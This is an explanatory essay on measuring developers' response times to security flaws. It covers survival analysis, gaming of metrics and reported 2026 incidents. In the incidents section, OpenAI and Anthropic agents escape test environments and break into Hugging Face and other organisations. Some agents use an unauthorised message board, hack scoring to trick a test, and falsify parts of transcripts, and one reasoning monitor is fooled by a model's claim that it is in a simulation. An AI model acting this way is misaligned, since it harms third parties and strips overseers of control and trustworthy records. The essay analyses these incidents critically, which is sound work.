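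Averages that leave out unfixed flaws also understate response times for AI tools. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) covers 53 flaws in servers that connect AI systems to outside tools. Maintainers fixed 41 of them an average of 37.3 days after the first public report. The other 12 were still unfixed after being public for an average of 92.3 days, so the mean for all 53 is at least about 50 days. The gap is much smaller when few reports remain open, as with Schoen's average for Project Zero's reports, which leaves out very few open cases.

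A survival curve avoids the problem by giving the share of reports still open on each day. For the invented developer it looks like this:

| Days since the report | Share still open |
|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | 100% |
| 10 to 59 | 40% |
| 60 to 180 | 20% |

A developer that fixed half its flaws on day 22 and half on day 23 would also have a mean of 22.5 days, but its curve would reach zero on day 23. Someone who reports a flaw to the first developer has a one in five chance of still waiting for a fix after six months, which is much more useful to know than the mean.

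People who want a single number often use the median, the day the curve falls to 50% or below. *Original Sin of npm* (2026), a study of vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages, points out that heavily censored cases distort the median less than the mean. But the invented developer's median is 10 days, and it would still be 10 days if the other 40 flaws stayed open forever. A better method, which Cyentia has used to compare vendors, is to give the time it takes to close 25%, 50% and 75% of cases. For the invented developer, those times are 10, 10 and 60 days, and it hasn't yet closed 90%.

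Drawing the curve is harder when reports have different ages. Suppose that 10 of the 20 open reports arrived only 30 days before the count. It's too early to say whether the developer will fix them by day 60, but it would be wasteful to ignore them, because they did stay open past day 10. The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) applies to flaws in the Linux kernel. It uses each case for as long as anyone has observed it:

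S(t) = ∏ (1 − d/n)

The product runs over every day up to *t* on which the developer fixed something, where *d* is the number of fixes that day and *n* is the number of reports still open and under observation just before. On day 10, the share still open falls to 1 − 60/100 = 40%. Only 30 of the remaining 40 reports can be followed to day 60. The developer fixes 20 of them that day, so the share falls to 0.4 × (1 − 20/30), or about 13%. The estimate is lower than 20% because it no longer counts the 10 recent reports as failures.

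A developer could exploit a weakness in the estimator. If the developer in the original example closed the 40 slow reports on day 5 as "by design", its published mean would fall from 22.5 days to 10, though it would have fixed no flaw sooner. An analyst who treated those closures as censored would get an even more flattering curve. The developer fixes all 60 reports still under observation on day 10, so the estimated share of reports still unfixed would drop to zero that day.

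Response times can mislead when reports closed as "by design" are treated as having dropped out of observation. Survival analysis assumes that reports that drop out would have been fixed about as quickly as those that stay in. That's reasonable for reports that arrived recently, but not for reports that the developer chose to drop. An analyst should count by-design closures as still unfixed unless someone independent agrees that the behaviour is harmless.

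### Honest differences between developers

Even when every report is counted, a slower record may only mean that a developer has harder or less urgent flaws to fix. Suppose the invented developer's 60 quick fixes were for severe flaws and its 20 slower ones for minor flaws. A rival fixes severe flaws in 8 days and minor ones in 50, so it is faster at both. But the rival fixed 20 severe flaws and 60 minor ones, so its mean is 39.5 days, compared with 22.5 for the invented developer. Comparing the developers separately at each level of severity avoids this error. It also shows whether the 20 reports still open on day 180 are trivial or critical, which probably matters more than anything else in the record.

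The type of product matters at least as much. A developer can fix a hosted chatbot for everyone within hours, but software on users' own machines stays vulnerable until they install the update. Lbath and colleagues cite evidence that a patch for such software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines in large organisations. They also cite data on 8.4 million vulnerable machines, in which silent automatic updates took 27 days to patch half the machines and manual updates took 41 days. A developer whose users update by hand may therefore have a shorter patch latency than one that updates automatically, yet leave people exposed for longer.

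When a developer supports several versions of a product, fixing a vulnerability may take several patches, and a developer that measures its response time to the first patch will look faster than one that measures to the last. In *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, Qi, Li and Wang (2026) examined 1,646 vulnerabilities in open-source software that needed more than one patch. The most common reason, in 830 cases, was that developers had to repair several versions or related projects separately. In the 753 of these cases with available dates, the last patch usually followed the first within a day, but in 60 it took more than a month. An AI company that runs one current version of its service mostly avoids this problem, though one that also distributes a coding tool may not.

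The number of reports a developer receives can change its record even if its staff work the same way. If the invented developer received 200 reports instead of 100 and made the same 80 fixes on the same days, its mean fix time would still be 22.5 days, but 60% of the reports would be open on day 180, rather than 20%. The quality of the reports matters too. According to Lbath and colleagues, the share that proved valid ranged from about 5% at curl in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL, an encryption library. At 5%, staff have to check about 20 reports to find one real flaw.

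A larger security team can fix more flaws, but whether to adjust for team size depends on what the comparison is for. A late fix leaves users equally exposed whether the team is careless or has only two people. Someone judging priorities should make allowances for a volunteer project, but not for a rich AI developer that has chosen to employ few security engineers, because that choice is part of the evidence about its priorities.

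### Ways to look faster

A developer that wants better figures has several options besides by-design closure. Each would have a different effect on the invented record.

| Manipulation | Effect on the record | Trace in the data | Counter-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late start of the clock | Starting at triage on day 8 cuts the mean from 22.5 days to 14.5 | Finders' dates are earlier than the developer's | Count from the finder's date |
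| Narrow scope | Excluding the kinds of flaw behind the 40 slow reports cuts the mean to 10 days | Many rejections, or a sudden improvement when the scope changes | Publish the number of rejections and the reasons |
| Lowered severity | Downgrading the 20 open reports leaves no severe flaw open | Ratings regularly below those of outsiders, often just under a threshold | Ask outsiders to re-rate a sample |
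| Silent fixes | Leaving out the 20 fixes from day 60 cuts the mean to 10 days | Security changes in the code with no advisory | Compare code changes with advisories |
| Duplicates | Merging the 20 open reports into one new report cuts the open share from 20% to about 1% | Old reports closed as duplicates of newer ones | Count each flaw once, from its earliest report |
| Narrow fixes | Blocking only the reported examples of the 20 slower flaws on day 10 cuts the mean to 10 days | A second report or patch for the same flaw | Reopen the original report |
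| Confidentiality terms | Silencing the finders of the 20 open flaws leaves outsiders with 80 fixes and no open reports | Many rewards but few public accounts | Give the terms an end date |

Most of these traces also have innocent explanations, so they justify asking questions but don't prove manipulation. For example, a developer may set a narrow scope because it is honest about what it can fix, as some developers are about jailbreaks.

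Finders can prevent some of the manipulation. Under a trial that began in 2025, Project Zero (2019) announces within a week that it has sent a vendor a report, which makes it hard for anyone to claim a later start date. When a vendor declines to fix a flaw, the team publishes the details and its own assessment of the vendor's response. It says this has made vendors much better at assessing its reports. The Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* likewise rules out keeping a flaw quiet because the vendor doesn't want to fix it, and provides for a summary of the initiative's communication with the vendor. These measures only work if the finder is in a position to refuse a vendor's confidentiality terms.

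Lowering severity ratings seems to be a smaller problem for conventional flaws. Project Zero reports that it rarely disagrees with developers about severity. The temptation to lower ratings may grow, though, because more deadlines now depend on them. Under Anthropic's 2027 rules, for example, a vendor that gets a flaw's rating lowered from high to medium will gain 15 days.

Silent fixes are harder to deal with. Project Zero has seen attackers study patches and quickly work out what they repair, so leaving a flaw out of the release notes may conceal it from customers better than from attackers. Vendors may do so to protect their reputations. Qi and colleagues suggest that vendors may have assigned fewer CVEs to their own products when the catalogue's rules gave vendors' opinions more weight, though they infer this from how the pattern changed after 2020. Anyone can check an open-source project's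 code for unannounced repairs, but checking a chatbot that runs on a developer's servers would require an auditor with inside access.

Genuine duplicate reports are also becoming more common as AI systems independently find the same flaws. A developer is right to merge these reports as long as it confirms that they describe the same flaw and keeps the date of the earliest report.

### Patches that don't finish the job

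Developers often release fixes that are too narrow without intending to deceive anyone, but these fixes can still make response times misleading. A 2018 flaw in Electron, a widely used tool for building desktop applications, let attackers run commands through specially written web addresses. *A large-scale analysis of the effectiveness of publicly reported security patches* (Woo, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes how the developers blocked a list of dangerous patterns. The list didn't handle capital letters properly, so attackers could still get through. The developers released a second patch and gave the remaining problem its own CVE identifier. A table of response times could therefore show two flaws, each fixed promptly, instead of one flaw that took two attempts to fix.

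Several studies have estimated how often a fix is incomplete. Li and Paxson's 2017 study, which Lbath and colleagues cite, found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes didn't fully remove the flaw. The figure is approximate because Li and Paxson extrapolated it from 50 suspicious cases they checked by hand. Woo and colleagues used an automated method on 8,100 patches and found that 476 (5.9%) needed a further patch. They confirmed that 239 of these could have caused further security problems. Among the AI tool servers, 4 of 41 fixes left the flaw exploitable.

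Qi and colleagues found incomplete fixes for 641 of 25,113 vulnerabilities (2.6%). This is probably an underestimate, because they looked for follow-up patches listed in a public database. For 84.6% of the unreliable patches that Woo and colleagues found, public reports didn't mention that another patch was necessary.

The same gap may explain why the studies differ on how long users wait for the complete fix. In Qi and colleagues' data, 336 of the 518 incomplete fixes with known dates had their final patch within a day. Li and Paxson excluded follow-ups that arrived within a day and also searched the projects' own histories. The typical wait in their sample was about half a year. Late follow-ups may be less likely to be recorded in the database. If so, public records are least reliable for the flaws that left users exposed longest.

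A few incomplete fixes can noticeably change a developer's average. If 6 of the invented developer's 60 quick fixes were incomplete, and it finished them only on day 100, the mean for its 80 fixed flaws would be about 29 days instead of 22.5.

One incomplete fix isn't good evidence of carelessness. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) identifies three common causes: developers mistook the visible crash for the underlying problem, overlooked similar code elsewhere, or introduced an error in a later change. Experts make such mistakes too, as Qi and colleagues found that founders, core developers and early collaborators wrote nearly all the patches that introduced new vulnerabilities. A pattern of incomplete fixes is more worrying, especially if outsiders keep finding what the developers missed.

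The Zero Day Initiative thinks there is such a pattern in the wider industry. Its Dustin Childs told IT Brew, a technology news site, in 2022 that 10% to 20% of the flaws it bought resulted from faulty or incomplete patches. That doesn't mean 10% to 20% of patches fail, because researchers may deliberately look for mistakes in recent patches. Still, the initiative saw the share as a sign of falling quality. Gorenc (2022), in *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches*, announced shorter deadlines for these flaws, which still apply:

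| Flaw left by a faulty patch | Time to fix it |
|---|---|
| Critical, with attacks under way or expected | 30 days |
| Critical or high severity, where the first patch gives some protection | 60 days |
| Others | 90 days |

If a vendor releases a poor patch on day 120, the initiative's normal deadline, and then receives another 90 days, it gets 210 days in total. A narrow fix can therefore gain the vendor time, though less than a fresh 120 days would. Project Zero is stricter. Under the policy that Willis (2020) announced, the team adds the details of an incomplete fix to the existing report, which may already be public, and gives the vendor no new deadline. This gives vendors a strong reason to get the fix right, but if a vendor makes an honest mistake, its users may have no protection when the details come out.

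### When speed becomes the target

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A short patch latency is useful evidence if it results from a developer caring about its users, but if the developer is just trying to improve the metric, it may be evidence only of that effort.

Hospitals have long had this problem with waiting times. In 2009 New Zealand told its emergency departments to admit, treat or discharge 95% of patients within six hours. According to *Beyond Targets* (Hamblin and Shuker, 2020), some hospitals stopped timing patients who hadn't left, or discharged them to short-stay units that existed only in name. *New Zealand's emergency department target* compared two measures of length of stay at four hospitals. The reported length of stay kept falling in 2011 and 2012, but the total, including time in short-stay units, had stopped improving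 in 2010. A software company would produce the same pattern if it moved reports it was slow to handle from "security flaw" to "product feedback".

Most of the earlier evidence of gaming came from systems with large payments or threats to people's jobs. But Hamblin and Shuker note that New Zealand hospitals gamed the target even though the country relied mainly on publishing the results and putting informal pressure on managers. A public ranking of AI developers might be enough to have the same effect. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic currently has a public target for fixing flaws in its own products, so their response times are probably less distorted by gaming than they would be under a ranking.

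The law matters most when outsiders can't check how a score was achieved. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* warns that once reported figures meet a target, neither the government nor the public can tell real success from gaming. The paper is about health care, but an outsider who sees only a developer's mean response time of 10 days would have the same problem. Seeing the full distribution helps, because manipulation can leave odd jumps at the target. A cluster of fixes on day 89 of 90 may just reflect hard work before a deadline, but a cluster of reports closed on day 89 without a fix is much more suspicious.

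Rewarding speed alone can also make repairs worse. In the invented example, suppose the 20 fixes on day 60 deal with the root causes. The developer could instead block only the reported examples on day 10, which would cut its published mean to 10 days. Suppose half of these narrow fixes work completely and attackers can get around the other half until the developer fixes them properly on day *T*. The root-cause fixes leave users exposed for 20 × 60 = 1,200 flaw-days, and the narrow fixes leave them exposed for 10 × 10 + 10*T*. Users are therefore better off with the narrow fixes if *T* is less than 110 and worse off if it is more.

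A quick, partial fix is often a good idea as long as the developer comes back to finish it. The developers of Chamilo, an online learning platform, did this in 2023 with a flaw that let attackers upload dangerous files. Qi and colleagues describe how they first blocked access to the upload folders, then released a proper filter 16 days later. But if a score measures only the time to the first patch, releasing the second doesn't improve it, and the engineers could raise the score more by starting on another report.

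How often this happens is unclear. Qi and colleagues list pressure to respond quickly among the reasons some vulnerabilities need several patches, but they didn't measure whether faster fixes fail more often. The Zero Day Initiative saw patch quality fall over a few years but didn't show that deadlines were the cause.

Defenders of targets can reply that a target may improve results even when people game it. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) found that England's four-hour limit for emergency departments cut affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes, even though doctors responded by treating patients more intensively and admitting more of them. The working-paper version also reports a 14% fall in mortality. In New Zealand, too, total stays really did get shorter before the improvement stopped.

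This reply works for only some kinds of gaming. A developer that rushes out a narrow fix to improve its score has at least made one attack harder, and one that hurries to meet a deadline has protected its users sooner. Starting the clock late or closing 40 reports as "by design" helps no one outside the company. The hospital researchers could also count deaths, which nobody had redefined to meet the target. There is no equally good count of the harm from unfixed flaws in AI products, so it would be much harder to show that a gamed target for patch latency had helped users.

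## What did the 2026 AI agent incidents reveal about incident response?

In July 2026 OpenAI repaired a compromised internal service in under six hours, but it took almost eight weeks to understand what the earliest warnings about its AI agents meant. By then the agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic soon found that its models had broken into three other organisations during tests. Because these incidents began in the developers' own testing, they are more closely related than any bug report to the decisions about training and release that outsiders rarely see.

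### A quick repair and a slow realisation

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents going online without permission | No effective escalation |
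| 27 June | An alert reports suspicious activity in the research network | Staff trace it to a hacking test and leave the test running |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over an internal service | Takes the service offline and starts repairs |
| 6 July | | Brings a rebuilt service online and reports a flaw to its supplier, JFrog |
| 7 July | | Restarts the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by a new route | |
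| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown attacker | |
| 19 July | An alert reports unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Investigates and begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | Makes the link and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Announces its involvement |

As vulnerability response, OpenAI's work on 5 and 6 July was excellent. The company opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC and had a rebuilt service running at 01:16 the next morning. It also told JFrog about the flaw within about a day of finding the compromise, which is very quick for reporting a flaw in another company's software.

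Agents were back on the internet 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. Like a patch that blocks only the reported example, the repair closed the known route but left the agents just as likely to look for another.

OpenAI took far longer to recognise the larger problem. It linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion about 55 days after the first warning in late May, 23 days after the June alert and 15 days after it discovered the compromised service.

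The delay seems to have come mostly from information not reaching the people who needed it. One team had seen the message board in May, and the staff who handled the June alert had traced it to agents using one. But OpenAI says the leaders of the July response were not aware of the board or its significance. They therefore treated the incident as a broken service and restarted the tests once they had fixed it.

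In June, staff decided to leave the test running after they had traced the alert to agents using a service in a way nobody intended. That weakens an otherwise reasonable defence of the decision, which is that a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so most of its alerts will be harmless. If such tests set off 50 alerts a month and only one mattered (invented figures), stopping every time would mean 49 pointless interruptions.

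OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it said that they "should" have, and acknowledged that weak escalation contributed to the incident.

For the most severe alerts, the company has since required staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The June test would probably have stopped under this rule if someone had classed the alert as severe.

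OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they may do less well on the next one. An earlier alert also helps only if people act on it, which they didn't do in June.

### Decisions before and after the public was watching

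OpenAI was much more cautious once the incident became public. In June it left a test running after an alert, and in July it restarted testing a day after repairing a serious compromise. After 20 July it blocked the test, shut down the family of models involved and paused some training of models it intended to release. On 26 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which models learn by trial and error, was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the company also delayed its next model, Astra.

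OpenAI therefore accepted an expensive delay of a kind that patching rarely requires, but it did so while customers, regulators and most of the AI industry were watching. Its decisions in June and early July, which nobody outside the company could see, are better evidence of its safety culture and much less flattering.

This comparison isn't entirely fair to OpenAI, because by late July it knew that its agents could break into another company, which it hadn't known in June. Some of the change must reflect better information, but an outsider can't tell how much.

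The shutdown also took longer than first reported inside the company. By 23 July staff had reported that all work using that family of models had stopped, but on 29 July OpenAI found another version still in use and shut it down.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face detected the break-in first. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, the company said it had noticed the intrusion "earlier this week", which was probably two to four days after the intrusion began. It had closed the flaws that let the attacker in and called in outside investigators, but it didn't know whose model was responsible.

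OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days after that, OpenAI staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials while investigating an alert about the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says that activity was not part of the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face compromise.

OpenAI's discovery therefore involved some luck. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, the company might have learned of its role only when Hugging Face worked it out. Hugging Face had a good chance of doing so, because it found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

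In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was true, but the post left out the warnings in May and June and the compromise on 5 July. Most readers would have thought that OpenAI had caught the problem promptly.

### Anthropic searches its records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on Thursday 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day, and by Friday it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organisations on Monday 27 July and published its account on Thursday 30 July.

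The review covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, led to a break-in. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed a break-in.

The search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic found it in August, after coming across overlooked test runs while gathering records for an outside review. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of these, and Anthropic used its Claude model to examine them. This review turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

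Anthropic deserves credit for looking, since nobody outside the company seems to have known about any of these incidents. But it already had the records and could have searched them earlier. It concedes that monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Better monitoring might still have missed the incident that most worried Anthropic. When the company tried a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, the monitor did not flag that incident. The model had written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated that claim as true. Anthropic's other new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

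### Detection lag and notification lag

The published dates give at least a rough detection lag for three incidents and a notification lag for two.

| Incident | Started | Developer noticed | Detection lag | Told those affected | Notification lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | 20 July | Same day |
| Anthropic: earliest of the first three | April | 24 July | 85 to 114 days | 27 July | 3 days |
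| Anthropic: fourth incident | January | August at the earliest | At least 182 days | Date not published | – |

The notification lags are short. Anthropic's three-day lag included a weekend, though an organisation with an intruder in its database would presumably have wanted to be told during the weekend. The third organisation waited longer, because Anthropic was still trying to reach it on 30 July.

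OpenAI's detection lag depends on what counts as the start of the incident and what counts as noticing it. Counting from the new route on 8 July to the alert on 19 July gives 11 days. Counting from 26 May, when agents first got unauthorised internet access through the internal service, gives almost zero, because a team noticed at around the same time. The second figure is far too favourable, since the company did not understand what was happening until 20 July. The lag should be measured to the point when someone with the power to act understands the problem, but outsiders can date that point only if the developer tells them.

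Based on the figures in the table, OpenAI detected an incident roughly ten times as fast as Anthropic did. The two companies faced very different problems, so this gap doesn't show that OpenAI monitors its models better.

OpenAI's incident was much easier to detect than Anthropic's. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, whereas each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single copy of a model. OpenAI's agents had already crashed an internal service and set off several alerts. Hugging Face also had a capable security team that announced the intrusion publicly, while the organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed theirs.

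Anthropic's review was quick partly because OpenAI had just shown it what to look for. Anthropic's tests ran in environments built by an outside company, Irregular, which could have noticed the problem too. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the four incidents show a weakness in the supply chain for testing, rather than four separate failures by models. If so, Irregular is partly responsible for Anthropic's long delay in detecting the problem.

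Another problem is that detection lag can be measured only for incidents that are detected. If Anthropic's first three incidents had each taken 100 days to detect and the fourth had taken 210, finding the fourth would have raised its average from 100 days to 127.5. If it had never searched, it would have had no detection lag to report. Averages of patch latency have the same flaw when they leave out unfixed reports, but in that case the reporter at least knows that the vulnerability exists.

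### What prompted each disclosure

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each went public about these break-ins only after someone else had published something.

| Incident | Who found it | What came before the developer's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face's announcement |
| Anthropic: first three | Anthropic | OpenAI's announcement |
| Anthropic: fourth | Anthropic | Preparation for an outside review |
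| Meta: unnamed company | Not public | A news report |

Meta revealed the least about its incident. According to Fortune (2026), it confirmed on 6 August that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's systems, after the news site The Information had reported the incident. In a statement carried in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed an error by Irregular. Irregular replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed the week before. WUWM (2026) reported that Meta wouldn't give journalists more details about what the model had done.

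Meta gave no dates, so outsiders can't calculate either lag. Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on 27 July, ten days before Meta's incident became public, so Meta may have known for some time. It may have been hoping that nobody would ask, or preparing its own announcement.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had documented 19 other unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models. The institute announced them itself on 4 August.

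OpenAI's first disclosure was also incomplete. A week later, the company added that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more in other tests. Calcalist's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*, citing Reuters, reports that the review had found more cases of agents escaping their test environments. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026), OpenAI sent EU regulators an incident report in September about agents that had taken over a German website earlier in the year.

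Many cases surfaced within weeks of the first search, so others had probably gone unnoticed for some time. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants developers to track such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

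### First accounts and fuller ones

OpenAI announced its involvement a day after making the link but took another 36 days to publish a full report. In between, it faced a lot of pressure to release more information. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who wanted "far more details" so that others could learn from the case. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, asked for a detailed transcript. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, posted a list of 13 points to investigate.

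OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report after a thorough review, but gave no date. Five days later, Hugging Face released a 23-page analysis of the attack. OpenAI had contributed to the analysis, but its own update that day was seven bullet points, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI then took the unusual step of letting some of its critics into its offices. Greenblatt and two METR researchers spent six days there and published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's report. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

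METR also found that the models already had a way to produce the test's answers, and broke in mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. This corrected OpenAI's first account, from July, which said the models broke in to get the solutions.

METR also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that the reviewers assessed. All the falsification they saw was small in scale, but a developer that relies on searching its records can't find what an agent has successfully removed from them.

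The review covers little of OpenAI's response. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the first warning in late May and the week in which the company worked out what had happened. The company's investigation and planned reforms were also outside the scope. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says that, except where noted in the report, no redaction affected anything important to its conclusions.

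The evidence for the dates of OpenAI's decisions therefore comes mainly from OpenAI itself, although it hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The decision of 27 June also makes its account fairly credible, since a company that wanted to mislead people would be unlikely to invent something so embarrassing. OpenAI may still have left things out. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the report omits the instructions OpenAI's researchers gave the agents and is less technical than Hugging Face's.

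Anthropic also had to correct its first account. In July it wrote that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developer intends. In a later assessment, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed, and that its early analysis was limited because it had wanted to disclose quickly.

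Anthropic was right not to wait for a correct explanation of the model's motives, because the affected organisations needed a fast warning much more. But both companies' early accounts were more favourable to them than their later ones. A developer that publishes quickly and never follows up would leave the more favourable account uncorrected, yet score just as well on notification lag as one that corrects it.

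Anthropic has since agreed to a broader outside review than OpenAI did. The reviewer, METR, gets an initial eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and interviews with employees who are allowed to share confidential information.

### The disclosure paradox

A developer that searches 141,006 test runs and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searches. Anthropic's review added three break-ins to its public record, and its second search added a fourth. A rival that ran the same tests but didn't review them would have a clean record, at least until a victim or a journalist noticed something. Other industries have long had this problem with counts of reported incidents.

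The consequences so far have fallen mostly on the companies that disclosed incidents. By 31 July, the day after Anthropic's announcement, the European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office had since sent both companies formal requests for information. The Office had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews story, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

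The European Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December. These could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Constantin (2026) explains in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers these incidents, so it isn't certain that the Commission has the power to act. In the United States, Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have asked it to preserve documents.

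The reports of the EU's plans don't mention Meta, even though Meta confirmed a break-in that involved the same testing company as Anthropic's. There may be good reasons for this, such as the incident being minor or the Commission dealing with it privately. But a developer deciding whether to search its old records would notice that the company that disclosed least seems to have had the least trouble.

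Regulators can't simply promise to leave alone any company that reports its own incidents. OpenAI's agents got into another company's production systems, and publishing a good report doesn't undo that. An investigation may answer questions the voluntary accounts left open, such as who decided to let the June test continue, and it isn't a punishment. The risk is that other developers will see only the subpoenas and possible fines.

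The outside reviewers at METR acknowledge that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this worry influenced some of their judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report. They stand by their conclusions. Still, if even independent reviewers soften their approach to keep companies willing to cooperate, published accounts will tend to describe incidents somewhat more mildly than the facts warrant.

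OpenAI has itself benefited from keeping an incident private. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into the company's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but didn't tell the public, because the hacker had stolen no customer or partner information. They also didn't inform law enforcement, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government.

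That reasoning is defensible, since no customer needed to change a password. But for about 15 months, anyone comparing developers by their public incidents would have missed OpenAI's breach. The company might have been more open in 2026 because it had changed, or only because Hugging Face had already published and was likely to identify OpenAI anyway.

A clean record is stronger evidence that a developer had no incidents if the developer has searched for them. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of developers have had one break-in of this kind. Anthropic's first search found three of the four incidents it now knows about, so assume that a search finds 75% of incidents and that developers publish whatever they find. If a developer searches and reports nothing, the chance that it had an incident falls from 60% to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.4), or about 27%.

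If another developer never searches, its incidents come to light only when a victim notices. Of the three victims whose experience is public, only Hugging Face noticed, so we can assume a one in three chance of that happening. If no incident comes to light, the probability falls only to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.4), or 50%. Both developers have the same clean record, and an outsider can tell them apart only if the first one publishes, even when it finds nothing, what it searched, how, and how much it might have missed.

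## Does fast response predict safety in other respects?

Organisations that patch quickly tend to suffer fewer breaches, though nearly all the evidence concerns organisations installing other companies' patches, not vendors writing their own. Weaker evidence links quick patching to other good security habits. Neither finding shows whether a company is careful about what its models can do, or whether it would postpone a release because of a bad test result. Oil refineries and hospitals have more experience of using one kind of safety to judge another, and the results have mostly been discouraging.

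### Do organisations that patch quickly have fewer breaches?

Outsiders can scan an organisation's network for signs of neglect, such as badly configured servers or infected machines that send spam. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015) tested whether such signs predict breaches. They collected 258 features of each network and trained a statistical model on roughly the earlier half of more than 1,000 incidents reported in 2013 and 2014. When they tested it on the later half, the model flagged 90% of the organisations that went on to have an incident and 10% of those that didn't.

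At those rates, most of the organisations the model flags would not have an incident, because well under 1% of the organisations in the data had a reported one. Suppose that 100 organisations out of 10,000 will have an incident. The model would flag 90 of them, but also 990 of the other 9,900, so only one in twelve flagged organisations would have an incident. An insurer could make money from such predictions, but they would be a poor basis for accusing any particular company of carelessness.

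The most relevant result, on the speed of clean-up, is that the length and frequency of a network's bad periods had about twice as much weight in the predictions as their severity. Liu and colleagues suggest that an organisation's people and procedures change more slowly than the threats it faces, so past responsiveness is a good guide to the future. This is similar to the argument for judging AI developers by their response to flaws. However, cleaning up infected machines isn't quite the same as patching. Only one of the five kinds of misconfiguration in the study involved a missing patch, and it ranked third in importance.

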